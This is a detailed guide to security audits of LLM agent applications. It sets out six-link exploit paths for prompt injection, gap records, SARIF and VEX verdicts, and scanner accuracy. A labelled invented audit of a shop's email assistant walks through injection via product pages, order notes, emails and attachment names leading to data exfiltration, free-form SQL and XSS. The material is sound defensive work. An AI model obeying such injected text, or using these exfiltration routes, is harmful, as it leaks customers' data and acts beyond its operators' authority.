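Several programmes require a demonstration that an exploit works. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* accepts reports of third-party prompt injection only if the behaviour is reproducible at least half the time. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (2026) describes an agent that tests Python code and marks a flaw as confirmed only when a run produces observable evidence of it. If several attempts fail, the agent labels the flaw "not triggered", which leaves open whether it exists.

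One reason to report unreproduced paths is that reproduction depends heavily on the tester. AgentFuzz and AgentLens both tested the Aider project, and one confirmed no flaws while the other confirmed eight. If a path survived only when an attack succeeded, the verdict on Aider's paths would have depended on which tool the auditor used. Reproduction also depends on the model, as it did for the OpenClaw flaws, and a company can change its model without changing the rest of the code.

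Some sinks are also unsafe or impossible to test before release. An auditor may have no test account for the payment service, and few companies would allow a test that emails every customer. Dismissing a real exploit path is also usually more harmful than reporting a false one. Removing an unnecessary tool before release may take an hour, whereas a stolen customer database can't be recovered.

OpenAI's threshold makes sense for a bounty programme, where staff have to decide which reports from strangers to pay for. It would be a poor rule for a release audit, because an attack that works 1 per cent of the time falls far below the threshold but has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

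An auditor can reasonably report that a path survives, even if nobody has reproduced it, when the code and configuration establish all six links. The report has to say that nobody has reproduced the path and describe any attempts. "Survives" then means that the design permits the attack, and developers can still prioritize demonstrated paths. A path is unresolved if any link depends on a guess about the production environment, even a plausible one.

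Failed attempts can still change a verdict by leading the auditor to a fact about the program. The logs usually show how far the attempt got:

| Where the attempt stopped | What to do with the verdict |
|---|---|
| The test environment crashed | Leave it alone and repair the environment |
| The text never entered the prompt | Mark link two unknown and find the step that removed it |
| The model didn't request the action | Leave it alone and record the attempt |
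| The program rejected the request | Mark link five unknown and examine the check |
| The action ran but caused no harm | Mark link six unknown and examine the sink's permissions |

The first row is easy to confuse with a failed attack when a tool runs hundreds of tests. *OpenAnt* (2026) describes an automated vulnerability finder that handles crashes separately, returning the error message to the model that wrote the test and retrying up to three times. Developers and auditors disagree most often about the third row, because the developer sees that the model refused, while the auditor sees that the program would have obeyed if the model had complied. If the check in the fourth row turns out to be a blocking control, the check refutes link five and closes the path, however many attempts failed.

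## Recording what the code cannot show

Some links depend on facts that no file in the repository contains. Suppose the shop's developers have moved several of the assistant's settings out of the code:

```
1  rules = console.get_prompt("shop-assistant")
2  tools = [find_order] + tool_server("parcel-tracking")
3  if flags.is_on("auto_refund"):
4      tools = tools + [refund]
5  docs  = search(help_pages, question)
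6  reply = model("current", rules, docs, question, tools)
```

Line 1 loads the system prompt from a web console, and line 2 adds tools that another company runs. Line 3 reads a feature flag, a switch that staff can change without editing the code. The help pages in line 5 have their own list of editors. In line 6, "current" is an alias that the model provider can point at a new model at any time. The shop's account with the payment company holds the permissions for the key that `refund` uses.

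| Fact outside the repository | Link it can leave unknown | Who can usually answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and payment permissions | 5 and 6: what the credential allows | The account's administrator |
| Feature flags | 4 or 5: whether production offers the tool or runs the check | Whoever manages the flags |
| Prompt in a remote console | 2: which placeholders the prompt contains | Anyone with access to the console |
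| Third-party tool server | 1 and 6: who writes its text, and what its tools can do | The server's operator |
| Editors of the retrieved documents | 1: whether an outsider can write there | The collection's administrator |
| Provider-side filters | Usually none | The model provider |
| Model version served | Usually none | The provider, or the application's logs |

The last two rows rarely change a verdict, because a provider's filter is normally a probabilistic control and link three usually depends on the prompt's contents, whichever model reads it. An auditor should still record the facts from both rows next to the results of any test attacks.

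Static tools seldom fill these gaps. AgentSecGraph, the analyser in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, does not infer which identity a deployed program runs under or what that identity may do. Some repositories contain a file that sets cloud permissions. It shows what the developers intended, but an administrator may have since changed the live account by hand.

### Four statements that reports confuse

A report that says "no issues with refunds" could mean that nobody looked at refunds, or that someone looked and saw nothing wrong. It could also mean that the code contains a limit nobody has tried, or that the assistant can't issue refunds at all. More exact wording keeps these apart:

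| Situation | Wording | Link five |
|---|---|---|
| Not examined | "We have not seen the payment key's permissions." | Unknown |
| Examined, nothing found | "We read every call to `payments.send` at commit 4f2a91c and found no limit on refunds." | Unknown until someone checks the payment account too |
| Control present, untested | "`refund` calls `check_limit` before it pays. We have not established which refunds `check_limit` rejects." | Unknown |
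| Refuted | "On 5 October 2026 the payment account showed that the production key cannot issue refunds." | Refuted |

The first three rows have the same mark but require different work. Someone has to open the payment account for the first, extend the search for the second, and read or run `check_limit` for the third.

An auditor who writes "nothing found" should also state what they were looking for, where, and in which version. The result is some evidence of danger if they were looking for a control, but some evidence of safety if they were looking for a path. For a scanner's clean result, the auditor should also record the scanner's version and settings.

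### The gap record

A gap record describes one missing fact precisely enough for someone else to supply it. The example covers the path from a customer's question to `refund`:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Link in doubt | Link five: a control may block the refund |
| Inspected | All application code and deployment files at commit 4f2a91c. No blocking control found. |
| Missing | The permissions of the production payment key |
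| Holder | M. Lindqvist, payments administrator |
| What would settle it | The key's permission page in the payment account. If it lists no refund permission, link five is refuted and the path is closed. If it lists one, link five is established. |
| Treatment until then | As if the path survives: `auto_refund` stays off |
| Expires | 19 October 2026, or when anyone replaces the key |

The fifth field is the hardest to write. An entry such as "Confirm that refunds are secure" doesn't tell the administrator what to look up. In a good entry, the auditor names an observation and explains what each possible result would mean. In this example, a refund permission is enough to establish link five only because the auditor has already checked every other place a control could be.

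If the development server uses a different key, a test refund there would not show whether the production key has permission to issue refunds. A successful refund with the production key would prove that it has the permission, but a rejection might only mean that the order was too old.

An account page has no commit to identify its exact version, as code does, so the auditor should note who saw the page and when, and keep an export or screenshot. If ten paths depend on the same key, one record can list all ten, so the administrator only has to answer the question once. A path that already has a refuted link needs no gap record for its other links.

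### Existing vocabularies

Several standards already have terms for an undecided result, and a team may have to use them because its tools or customers expect them.

#### SARIF

Agent Audit, the scanner by Zhang and colleagues, can export SARIF, a file format for static analysis results. The industry body OASIS approved version 2.1.0 in March 2020, and its *Static Analysis Results Interchange Format (SARIF) Version 2.1.0 Errata 01* (2023) made small corrections. A copy of the schema on Hugging Face lists six kinds of result: `pass`, `fail`, `open`, `review`, `notApplicable` and `informational`. A result with no stated kind counts as `fail`.

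Two of the kinds, `open` and `review`, suit unknowns. In a 2019 discussion on the OASIS mailing list, members of the SARIF committee explained that `open` means the user needs to give the tool more information, while `review` means a person needs to look at the code. Their example of `review` was an accessibility checker that can't tell whether a page relies on colour alone to convey something important. The payment key's permissions would be `open`, and a check like `check_limit`, which a person has to read and judge, would be `review`.

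A build that stops only for high-severity findings can let through an unresolved path exported as `open`. GitLab's *SARIF "kind" not handled*, a user's report about a program that converts SARIF files, quotes the standard's rule that any kind other than `fail` has severity level "none" by default. The user proposed that the converter treat `open` and `review` like `fail`, which would avoid this problem.

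SARIF also lets a team suppress a result, with a written justification and a status of `accepted`, `underReview` or `rejected`. According to OASIS, suppressions help a team show an auditor that it has looked at every required result and either fixed it or decided not to. But development tools usually hide suppressed results, so a team that suppresses an unresolved path needs to keep the gap record somewhere else.

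#### VEX

Suppliers use VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) to tell customers whether a vulnerability affects a product. *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023), published by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, defines four statuses: `not_affected`, `affected`, `fixed` and `under_investigation`. Each statement needs a version number and the times when its author first issued and last updated it, but it doesn't need an expiry date. An `under_investigation` status should change once the investigation ends, but the requirements set no deadline.

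VEX has no default status, so a customer can't assume `not_affected` when a supplier reports no status. This keeps "not examined" separate from "refuted". VEX also has no status for "examined, nothing found", and a supplier who reports that result as `not_affected` claims more than the examination showed.

A supplier can justify `not_affected` with one of five standard reasons. Here they are with rough equivalents for the shop's assistant:

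| Justification | Equivalent for the refund path |
|---|---|
| `component_not_present` | The application doesn't include the payment library |
| `vulnerable_code_not_present` | The library is there, but this build leaves out its refund function |
| `vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path` | The function exists, but no model call can lead to it |
| `vulnerable_code_cannot_be_controlled_by_adversary` | No outsider's text can influence the call |
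| `inline_mitigations_already_exist` | A blocking control rejects the refund |

CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022) gives examples of each justification and warns that an attacker may be able to divert a program from its expected path of execution. In an agent, this takes no special technique, because the model can call any tool the program offers. The third justification therefore holds only if the program never offers the tool, or rejects every call to it.

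The fifth justification requires protections that the attacker can't subvert and the user can't configure or disable. An injection classifier fails this test because different wording may get past it. A feature flag that each customer can change also fails, even if it is off in most installations. But under the definition, the protections only have to completely prevent exploitation by known attack vectors, so a supplier could argue that a filter that stops every published injection qualifies. A blocking control also has to stop injections that nobody has written yet.

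#### Common Criteria and SP 800-53A

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, has three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. Every verdict starts as inconclusive and stays that way until the evaluator has grounds for one of the others. A product passes overall only if every part of the evaluation passes, so one inconclusive verdict prevents certification. However, the evaluation can state facts about the customer's environment as assumptions. For example, it could assume that administrators restrict the payment key, and the certificate would then mean little for a customer whose administrators don't restrict it.

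NIST's SP 800-53A, the US government's guide to assessing security controls, has two findings, "satisfied" and "other than satisfied". Assessors use the second both when a control appears to have a weakness and when they couldn't get enough information to judge it. Readers have to check the assessor's notes to tell which, and a count of the findings doesn't show how many controls couldn't be judged.

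All four vocabularies can describe something about a model call, but each lacks a term that an audit needs:

| Vocabulary | What it can express about a model call | What it has no term for |
|---|---|---|
| SARIF | The code before and after the call, and that the tool couldn't decide | Which link is unknown |
| VEX | That no outsider can control the effect, or that a protection stops it | An attacker who could trigger the effect but would gain nothing (link six) |
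| Common Criteria | That the evaluator has reached no verdict on a fixed version | A model that the provider replaces without notice |
| SP 800-53A | Whether a control around the call works as intended | An outsider who uses a valid credential through the model |

A team can still export its verdicts in any of these formats, with the gap record attached or linked as free text.

### What static checks can detect before deployment

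Some gaps can't be closed before release, and the team then hopes that production logs will supply the answer. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, examine when that hope is justified. They write L for the record that a system leaves and π for a policy, such as "a refund requires a manager's approval". Checking the policy against the record has three possible results:

π(L) ∈ {comply, violate, ⊥},

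where ⊥ means that the record can't decide the question. If the policy depends on a field that no relevant entry in L contains, the result is always ⊥, however many events the system logs. Suppose the shop plans to release the assistant and check later whether a manager approved each refund. If the log stores the amount and the time but not the approver, the gap will still be there after a million refunds. An auditor can discover this before release by reading the code that writes the log.

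Static checks can detect several problems of this kind. The researchers' example is a company's agent that reads customer records and sends emails for an employee. A scan could report that the email function writes no structured log, that the database query has no step for human approval, and that no signature or fixed version protects the information about where an add-on came from. These findings show that the company may be unable to establish what happened if the agent breaks a rule, but they don't prove that it will break one.

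To see how common such weaknesses are, the team used an Agent Audit scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scan produced 617 security findings. Agent Audit rated 269 of them (44 per cent) critical and put 134 of the 617 in its highest confidence tier. Tool functions that accept unvalidated input from a model accounted for 64 per cent of the findings.

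These are a scanner's warnings, and the paper doesn't report how many a person confirmed. A separate scan of OpenClaw, the personal assistant, with a later version of the tool gives some idea of how much the total can shrink. Automatic triage classified 615 of the 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions wide privileges. It marked 31 of the remaining 65 as confirmed and left 34 for a person to review. The same privileges could be a serious flaw in a product that installs extensions from strangers, so the severity of a finding depends heavily on how people deploy the software.

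Nian and colleagues treat the 617 findings as indirect evidence that these projects would be hard to audit after an incident. The inference is weak, since a function that accepts unchecked input may still keep a perfect log. They also acknowledge that the evidence comes from tools they built and only from open-source projects.

### Releasing with an unresolved path

A team that treats unknown as unsafe handles every unresolved path as if it survived. It can often leave out the doubtful sink rather than delay the whole product. For example, the shop could launch the assistant with `auto_refund` off while staff continue to process refunds by hand. The rule also gives whoever has the missing fact a reason to supply it.

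DefectDojo, a program for tracking vulnerabilities, partly follows this rule when it imports VEX statements. It keeps findings active if their status is `under_investigation` or one it doesn't recognise, because a future status "must never silently suppress a real vulnerability". But it rates findings under investigation "Info" in severity, so a team that looks only at serious findings could miss them.

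The rule can hold back a feature indefinitely when nobody will supply the missing fact. For example, the operator of the parcel-tracking server may refuse to describe its internal permissions, and the shop would then have to do without parcel tracking. If many paths get stuck this way, developers will be tempted to mark unknown links as refuted to get the product released, and the audit will become less reliable than if it had allowed exceptions.

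The alternative is to accept the unknown, with a named owner and a limit on the harm. A good limit holds whatever the missing fact turns out to be. Suppose the program caps refunds at £20 each and 50 a day, and the acceptance lasts 14 days. The most that attackers could take is

£20 × 50 × 14 = £14,000.

The shop can compare this with the cost of processing refunds by hand for two weeks, and it doesn't need to guess how likely an attack is. The calculation works only if the cap is itself a blocking control and code outside the model counts the refunds.

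Such a calculation is seldom possible for data theft, because one message can leak a customer's whole history and nobody can retrieve it. Unresolved paths to irreversible or unlimited effects should therefore count as unsafe. It is reasonable to accept any other unresolved path if the limit on its effects is sound and the owner can switch off the sink without anyone's permission.

The main drawback of acceptance is that it tends to become permanent. The owner changes jobs, or renews the record every fortnight without looking for the missing fact. As a precaution, the program can turn the tool off when the record expires, so that someone has to decide to keep it on.

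Detailed logging can help the owner notice an attack sooner. Aegis, a tool from the same research group as *Auditable Agents*, checks each call before it runs and keeps a signed record of it. In the group's tests, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, a tiny delay compared with the seconds a model takes to reply. It also flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. But a log alone doesn't stop a refund, so it can't replace the limit.

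### Reopening a closed path

If the auditor writes the fact that closed a path next to the verdict, the team knows which changes should reopen it:

| Change | Closed paths to examine again |
|---|---|
| A new placeholder, or new editors for a document collection | Those with no outsider's text in the prompt |
| A new tool, or a new parameter on an existing one | Those where the reply couldn't reach the sink |
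| An edit to a check, or to a flag that controls it | Those that the check blocked |
| A new permission on a credential | Those that a narrow credential blocked, or where the writer gained nothing |
| A framework upgrade | Those that relied on the framework's behaviour |
| A return to an earlier release | Those closed by a later fix |

Reopening a path can also make unanswered questions relevant again. Nobody needed to know whether outsiders could edit the help pages while link five was refuted, but if the control that refuted it disappears, the auditor needs to find out.

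A rollback to an earlier release is easy to overlook. CISA's 2022 examples include a product that still contains an old, vulnerable program in case the supplier needs to restore it. Under VEX, the supplier can call the product unaffected because the old program doesn't run, but it will run if someone restores it during an outage.

A new model version makes earlier test attacks out of date, but it doesn't reopen a path that a blocking control closed. If it comes with provider-run tools, such as web search, it may also add sources and sinks missing from the original inventory.

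Many of these changes leave no trace in the repository. Agent Audit can compare a new scan with a saved baseline and report only the differences, which spares developers repeated warnings. But if an administrator gives the payment key a new permission, the code stays the same and the comparison shows no difference. The scanner also has a rule that detects when a tool server's configuration differs from a saved baseline. A person has to watch for other changes, and a note in the payment account telling administrators to inform the auditor before they change the key may work better than any scan. Where nobody will announce a change, as with the permissions inside another company's tool server, a closed verdict needs an expiry date, as a gap record does.

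## A complete audit of one application

Larkfield, an online shop for camping equipment, plans to release an assistant that answers customers' email. The shop and its audit are invented, including the names, dates and test results, but the code patterns are realistic and several of the flaws have counterparts in real products. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) assesses a similar system, an agent that answers support email for a small booking company and can query its production database.

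### Sources, sinks and prompt

For each incoming email, Larkfield's program runs this code:

```
1   ticket = load_ticket(ticket_id)
2   orders = find_orders(ticket.customer)
3   rules  = "Answer this customer. Query only this customer's rows."
4   facts  = join(ticket.subject, ticket.body, ticket.file_names, orders)
5   msgs   = [system(rules), user(facts)]
6   tools  = [product_page, run_query, draft_refund, send_reply]
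7   reply  = model(msgs, tools)
8   while reply.tool_calls:
9       msgs  = msgs + [reply] + run(reply.tool_calls)
10      reply = model(msgs, tools)
11  ticket.summary = model("Summarise in one line: " + facts)
```

The program identifies the customer by matching the sender's address to an account. The orders in line 2 include any notes the customer typed at checkout. Line 11 makes a separate model call to write a summary for the console where staff read tickets.

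| Source | Least trusted writer | Enters the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Email subject and body | Anyone who knows the support address | Line 4 |
| Attachment names | Anyone who knows the support address | Line 4 |
| Order notes | The customer who placed the order | Line 4 |
| Manufacturers' product pages | Anyone who can post a question there | Line 9 |
| Query results | Any customer, through names, addresses and notes | Line 9 |

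| Sink | What the model supplies | Credential | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| `send_reply` | Recipient and text | Support mailbox key | Email to anyone from the support address |
| `run_query` | A complete SQL query | Database login on the production server | Unknown |
| `draft_refund` | An order number | Key to the finance system's drafts | Filling in a refund form |
| `product_page` | A product number | The server's network connection | Fetching the page listed in Larkfield's catalogue |
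| Staff console | A one-line summary | The staff member's login | Reading and answering every ticket |

These tables give 25 pairs of source and sink. The five that end at `product_page` are closed, because the program takes the web address from the catalogue. An outsider could at most influence which product pages the server requests. Most of the other pairs depend on the same facts as one of these four paths:

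| Link | 1. Product page to email | 2. Order note to refund | 3. Email body to database | 4. Attachment name to console |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Outsider writes the source | Established | Established | Established | Established |
| 2. Text reaches the prompt | Established | Established | Established | Established |
| 3. Text can change the output | Established | Established | Established | Established |
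| 4. Output reaches the sink | Established | Refuted | Established | Established |
| 5. No blocking control | Established | Refuted | Unknown | Established |
| 6. Effect exceeds the writer's authority | Established | Established | Unknown | Established |
| **Verdict** | **Survives** | **Closed** | **Unresolved** | **Survives** |

### Path 1: product page to outbound email

Some manufacturers let visitors post questions on their product pages. `product_page` turns the whole page into text, and line 9 adds it to a prompt that already contains the customer's name, address and orders. A visitor's question is free text, so the first three links hold. The fourth link holds because the model chooses both the recipient and the text of the email. The developers allowed any recipient because customers sometimes ask Larkfield to send an invoice to someone else.

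For link five, the auditor read the code and the mail provider's settings and found no limit on recipients. Link six holds because a stranger has no right to see customers' addresses or to send email as Larkfield.

The path would still exist even if nobody reproduced it, but a demonstration makes it harder for the developers to dismiss. *The Framing Gap* describes a safe way to run such tests. The secret is an invented string that gives no access to anything, and mock tools record their arguments without sending them. For the one test on a real product, the researchers used their own account and a destination they owned.

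Larkfield's auditor also used real email between test accounts, because a mock mail function would have skipped any control inside the mail service. The test installation had one invented customer, whose address contained a marker string. The installation's catalogue pointed to a copy of a product page with an added question worded as an instruction. The incoming email contained only a question about whether a tent came with pegs. In 2 of 20 runs, the marker arrived in a second mailbox that the auditor owned. Because the test had used a copy of the page, the auditor confirmed that anyone with a free account can post questions on the manufacturer's real page.

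> Path 1 remains open at commit 83be07d. Anyone who can post a question on a manufacturer's product page may cause the assistant to email a customer's details to an address the poster chooses. We reproduced this in 2 of 20 runs in a test account on 14 September 2026.

The obvious repair is to remove the recipient from the tool's parameters and send every reply to the address in the customer's account, as NCC Group advises for arguments that the backend can look up. But the reply could still contain an image whose web address includes the data, as in EchoLeak, and the data would leak if the customer's mail program loaded the image.

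Van hamme and colleagues' case study shows why the repair has to cover both routes. They rated the theft of other customers' records by a malicious customer at 9 on a scale from 1 to 9. Running the agent's shell commands in a container with no network left the rating at 9, because the messaging tool ran outside the container and the agent's Telegram replies could still include images. The rating fell to 3 when they assumed limits on email recipients and removed data-carrying web addresses from replies. This follows from how they calculate likelihood:

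likelihood = min over objectives of (max over routes to that objective).

The attacker has to achieve every objective, such as steering the model and getting the data out, but needs only one route to each. Blocking one route therefore makes no difference while an equally easy one remains. The ratings are expert judgements, and the lowest possible for a high-impact harm is 3, so the scale has no rating for a closed path.

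Larkfield's developers fix the recipient and switch to plain-text replies, from which the program removes every web address except Larkfield's own.

### Path 2: order note to refund

A customer can type anything in an order note, and line 4 puts the note in the prompt. The sink is the refund payment. `draft_refund` checks that the order belongs to the ticket's customer and that the customer has already requested a return on the website. It then fills in a form in the finance system, where a staff member approves or rejects the refund.

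Staff approval alone would be a probabilistic control. The path is closed because the model's output has no effect on what staff see. The approval screen shows the order, the amount and the customer's card from the database, and no text from the model. It also lists every return request by date, whether or not the assistant has drafted a form, so a note that triggers a draft doesn't influence which requests staff consider. A clerk may still approve a bad refund, but the order note can't make this more likely through the assistant.

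The auditor marks link four as refuted. Link five is refuted too, because the finance system's settings show that the assistant's key can write drafts but can't approve or pay them. This looks like two layers of protection, but both findings depend on the finance system paying only what staff have approved. The auditor therefore puts that fact in the verdict:

> Path 2 is closed. The finance system pays a refund only after a member of staff approves it, and the approval screen contains no text from the model. The path would need to be reopened if anything else could trigger a payment.

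### Path 3: email body to database query

Customers sometimes ask questions that the order lookup can't answer, such as how much they have spent on tents since 2022. The developers therefore gave the model `run_query`, which runs any SQL it receives. The email is in the prompt and the model writes the whole query, so the first four links hold. The model can then put the results in its reply. Restricting the reply to the customer who sent the email doesn't help, because that customer may be the attacker.

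The only limit in the repository is the instruction in line 3 to query this customer's rows. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) examines systems that also receive an access policy in the prompt. The model's query may use forbidden tables or columns even when permitted data is enough to answer the question. This can happen without an attacker, so the instruction isn't a blocking control.

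The database may enforce its own limit, depending on the permissions of the role (database account) that the assistant uses. The program reads its login from `ASSISTANT_DB_URL`, an environment variable that only the production server sets, and nothing in the repository identifies the role.

A 2025 demonstration by General Analysis shows how much the database role matters. A message in a support ticket could make a developer's coding agent read private tables in a Supabase database and copy their contents into a field the attacker could see. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) responds that its MCP server does not bypass row-level security, which limits the rows a role can read or change. But Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes General Analysis's explanation that the agent used `service_role`, which is exempt from those limits. Both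 accounts can be true because the database can enforce row-level security on other roles while exempting the agent's.

Supabase knew of no customer who had lost data this way. It had wrapped query results in warnings and experimented with classifiers. These measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. It also offers a read-only mode, but says that injected text can still lead an agent to disclose data in that mode.

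> Path 3 is unresolved because the text of an email can influence a free-form database query, and we have not seen the permissions of the role that runs the query.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Links in doubt | Five and six: the database may limit queries to the customer's own rows |
| Inspected | All code and deployment files at commit 83be07d. No limit found except an instruction in the prompt. |
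| Missing | The role in `ASSISTANT_DB_URL`, and everything it can read |
| Holder | R. Okafor, database administrator |
| What would settle it | The role's attributes and memberships, and the policies on every table it can read. If no query can return another customer's rows, links five and six are refuted and the path is closed. Otherwise both are established and the path survives. |
| Treatment until then | As if the path survives: `run_query` stays off |
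| Expires | 28 September 2026, or when anyone changes the role |

### Path 4: attachment name to staff console

Attachment names are part of `facts`, so the summary in line 11 may repeat them, as in "Customer sent broken-pole.jpg and wants a replacement". The console shows the summary on two pages:

```
ticket.html:  <p>{{ summary }}</p>
queue.html:   <td>{{ summary | safe }}</td>
```

The template system normally escapes text, converting characters such as angle brackets so that the browser displays them instead of treating them as HTML. The word `safe` turns escaping off. A developer had added it so that the model could put urgent words in bold.

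A blocking control has to cover every route. The escaping works in `ticket.html` but fails in the queue, which staff see as soon as they log in. When the auditor sent an attachment whose name contained a harmless formatting tag, the queue displayed part of the name in bold. An attacker could try a name that makes the browser run a script, and the console has no browser policy to stop it. The script would act with the staff member's login and could read or answer any ticket.

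The auditor also checked whether such a script could approve refunds, because that would have undermined the verdict on path 2. It can't, because the finance system has its own web address and login and rejects requests from other sites.

Both halves of this path have appeared in real products. ITPro's *Flaw in Lenovo’s customer service AI chatbot* reports that researchers made the chatbot produce HTML that could send a support agent's session cookie to an outside server. An attacker with the cookie could log in as that agent without a password. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-40873* describes how, in the open-source email suite mailcow, a crafted attachment name alone could let an attacker take over an administrator's account when the administrator viewed the message in quarantine.

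Developers often have to fix escaping one page at a time. Aikido's *xss vulnerabilities in mailcow* describes the quarantine flaw and another on a log page, which the developers fixed by escaping a single value. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-38446* reports that several staff pages in osTicket, a help-desk program, displayed a ticket's title without escaping it. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-32754* describes a similar flaw in FreeScout, another help-desk program, which inserted unescaped email text into staff notifications. Larkfield's auditor therefore also searched the notification and export templates for `summary`, but found no further uses.

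Path 4 remains a possible vulnerability because `queue.html` does not escape the summary, although `ticket.html` does. Anyone who can email the support address may be able to run a script in a staff member's browser.

### The release decision

On 15 September, Larkfield's head of support decides to release the assistant after these changes:

| Path | Change before release | Verdict on the new version |
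|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed recipient, plain text, no outside web addresses | Closed |
| 2 | None | Closed |
| 3 | Remove `run_query` from the tools and reject any call to it | Closed while the tool is off; the gap record stays open |
| 4 | Remove `safe` from `queue.html` | Closed |

The changes to path 1 stop the theft of customer data, but a question on a product page can still influence what the reply tells the customer. A stranger has no right to make Larkfield give a false answer, so the auditor records this as a separate path that remains open. The head of support accepts it until 31 October, on condition that staff read every reply that draws on a product page and send it themselves. Staff may miss a false answer, but each reply goes to only one customer and contains no outside web addresses.

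The auditor reads the changed code before release and repeats the tests for paths 1 and 4. Removing `run_query` has little effect on customers, because most ask about a recent order, which line 2 has already looked up.

### Evidence that closes path 3

On 18 September the database administrator replies that every table with customer data has row-level security. The policy compares each row with a variable that the program sets when it opens a ticket:

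```
USING (customer_id = current_setting('app.customer')::bigint)
```

This is a common design. AWS's *Row-level security recommendations* uses it to separate tenants, and Brown's *Row Level Security* describes a version for Svix, a webhook provider. Brown's version returns no rows if the program doesn't set the variable.

The design doesn't protect `run_query`, because a query can also change the variable. 2ndQuadrant's *Application users vs. Row Level Security* (2016) warns that the design "collapses once you allow the users to run arbitrary SQL". Brown's PostgreSQL policy offers little protection if arbitrary SQL can reset the account number, although he presents row-level security partly as a defence against such SQL. In ClickHouse, another database that Brown covers, the program can set the variable and then lock it by switching to read-only mode. Larkfield uses PostgreSQL, so the administrator's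 answer establishes links five and six. Path 3 would remain open if the team switched `run_query` on.

2ndQuadrant suggests signing the variable with a secret that the query can't read. Larkfield instead creates a database role for each customer with an open ticket, and the program logs in directly as that role:

```
1  ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
2  CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders FOR SELECT TO ticket_readers
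3      USING (customer_role = current_user);
```

If the program logged in as a shared role and then switched to the customer's role, a query could switch back to the shared one. A reply below 2ndQuadrant's article warns of the same problem with raw SQL.

Let C be the customer's own rows. To close the path, the evidence has to establish that

rows(q) ⊆ C for every query q that the model could write.

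PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* explains several exceptions that could break this condition, so the auditor asks for more than the policy itself:

| Evidence | What could expose other customers' rows |
|---|---|
| The role's attributes | Superusers and roles with `BYPASSRLS` ignore row policies |
| The tables' owners | An owner normally ignores the policies unless the table has `FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY` |
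| Each table's settings | Policies have no effect while row security is off |
| Every policy on each table | PostgreSQL joins ordinary policies with OR, so one broad policy can expose every row |
| The role's memberships | A role also has the privileges of the roles it belongs to |
| Functions and views | Some run with their owner's privileges and can return hidden rows |

The administrator's second reply, on 25 September, covers all six and shows that the role can only read. Read-only access also prevents a leak through attempted writes. PostgreSQL ignores row policies when it checks unique and foreign keys, so the result of a write could reveal that a hidden row exists.

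Read-only access without row limits would not have prevented the theft of records, because reading a record is enough to steal it. In Van hamme and colleagues' study, a read-only role did reduce the risk of corrupted booking records from 6 to 3.

> Path 3 is closed because the program logs in as the customer's own database role, which can read only that customer's rows. A change to the role, its memberships, a policy or the reply's recipient would require auditing this path again.

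The recipient is on that list because anyone can forge a customer's address on an email. The query would then return the real customer's rows, and only the repair to path 1 ensures that the reply goes to that customer.

Before enabling `run_query`, the team must also guard against queries that could overload the database. Van hamme and colleagues suggest PostgreSQL's built-in time limit, but free-form SQL can change that setting for later queries in the same session. Larkfield's program therefore runs its own timer and cancels slow queries.

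### A feature that reopens path 2

In November the finance team adds instant refunds. A scheduled job now pays any draft of £25 or less without staff approval. The change is in the finance system's repository, not the assistant's.

The amount and the card still come from the database, and no text from the order note reaches the payment. But the model's call to `draft_refund` now determines whether Larkfield pays. A customer could request a return, keep the goods and use an order note to trigger the draft. Larkfield could tell the model to wait for the parcel, but the note might override that instruction.

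Selection now establishes link four. Link five also holds, because a key that can only write drafts can now cause a payment. Customers still have no right to approve their own refunds, so all six links hold and path 2 survives.

The finance team notices because the auditor had added the verdict's reopening condition to the finance system's release checklist. The team changes the job to pay only after the warehouse has scanned the returned goods. An order note can then affect at most the timing of a refund that Larkfield already owes. This refutes link six and closes the path again. But the verdict now depends on the warehouse's records, so the auditor adds them to the reopening conditions.

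## How accurate the method is and what it misses

Larkfield's auditor had full access to one small program and traced every path by hand. Published accuracy measurements cover only tools that automate parts of this work. Most of these tools follow data towards a sink and leave a person to judge what the writer of the source is allowed to do.

### TaintP2X

TaintP2X, the scanner by He and colleagues, works in three stages:

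1. It marks model replies as sources. Its 97 predefined calls include 49 from model providers and 48 from libraries such as LangChain. Developers often wrap these calls in functions of their own, so a language model reads the surrounding code and adds the wrappers to the list.
2. It traces forwards from the sources and backwards from 236 sink functions, then looks for complete paths through the functions that both searches reached.
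3. A language model discards paths whose prompts an outsider can't influence, and paths that it thinks a sanitizer has made safe.

He and colleagues tested the scanner on 35 known flaws in open-source projects, and it found 27 (77.1 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 61 to 88 per cent if the flaws were a random sample, but they weren't. Seventeen came from the work on two earlier tools and the rest from searches of public vulnerability reports. Fourteen of the 35 are in LangChain or its experimental package, so a scanner that handles LangChain's usual patterns has an advantage on this test.

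In the larger trial, the scanner reported 101 paths in 75 of 4,772 repositories (1.6 per cent). He and colleagues sent 40 reports to developers, who confirmed 7 and fixed 5. The other 33 may include real flaws that nobody has looked at yet. Some of the unsent findings were in test or demonstration code, where even a real path does no harm in production.

### Real paths that pruning discarded

He and colleagues also switched the scanner's parts on one at a time. The precision figures, meaning the share of reported paths that are real, follow from their counts:

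| Configuration | Real paths | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing alone | 79 | 139 | 36.2% |
| With wrappers added as sources | 95 | 168 | 36.1% |
| With a model checking each path | 85 | 47 | 64.4% |
| Full system, with a model also checking who controls the prompt | 78 | 36 | 68.4% |

Pruning nearly doubles precision, but it reduces the number of real paths found from 95 to 78. That is a loss of 17, although the published table lists only 4 misses.

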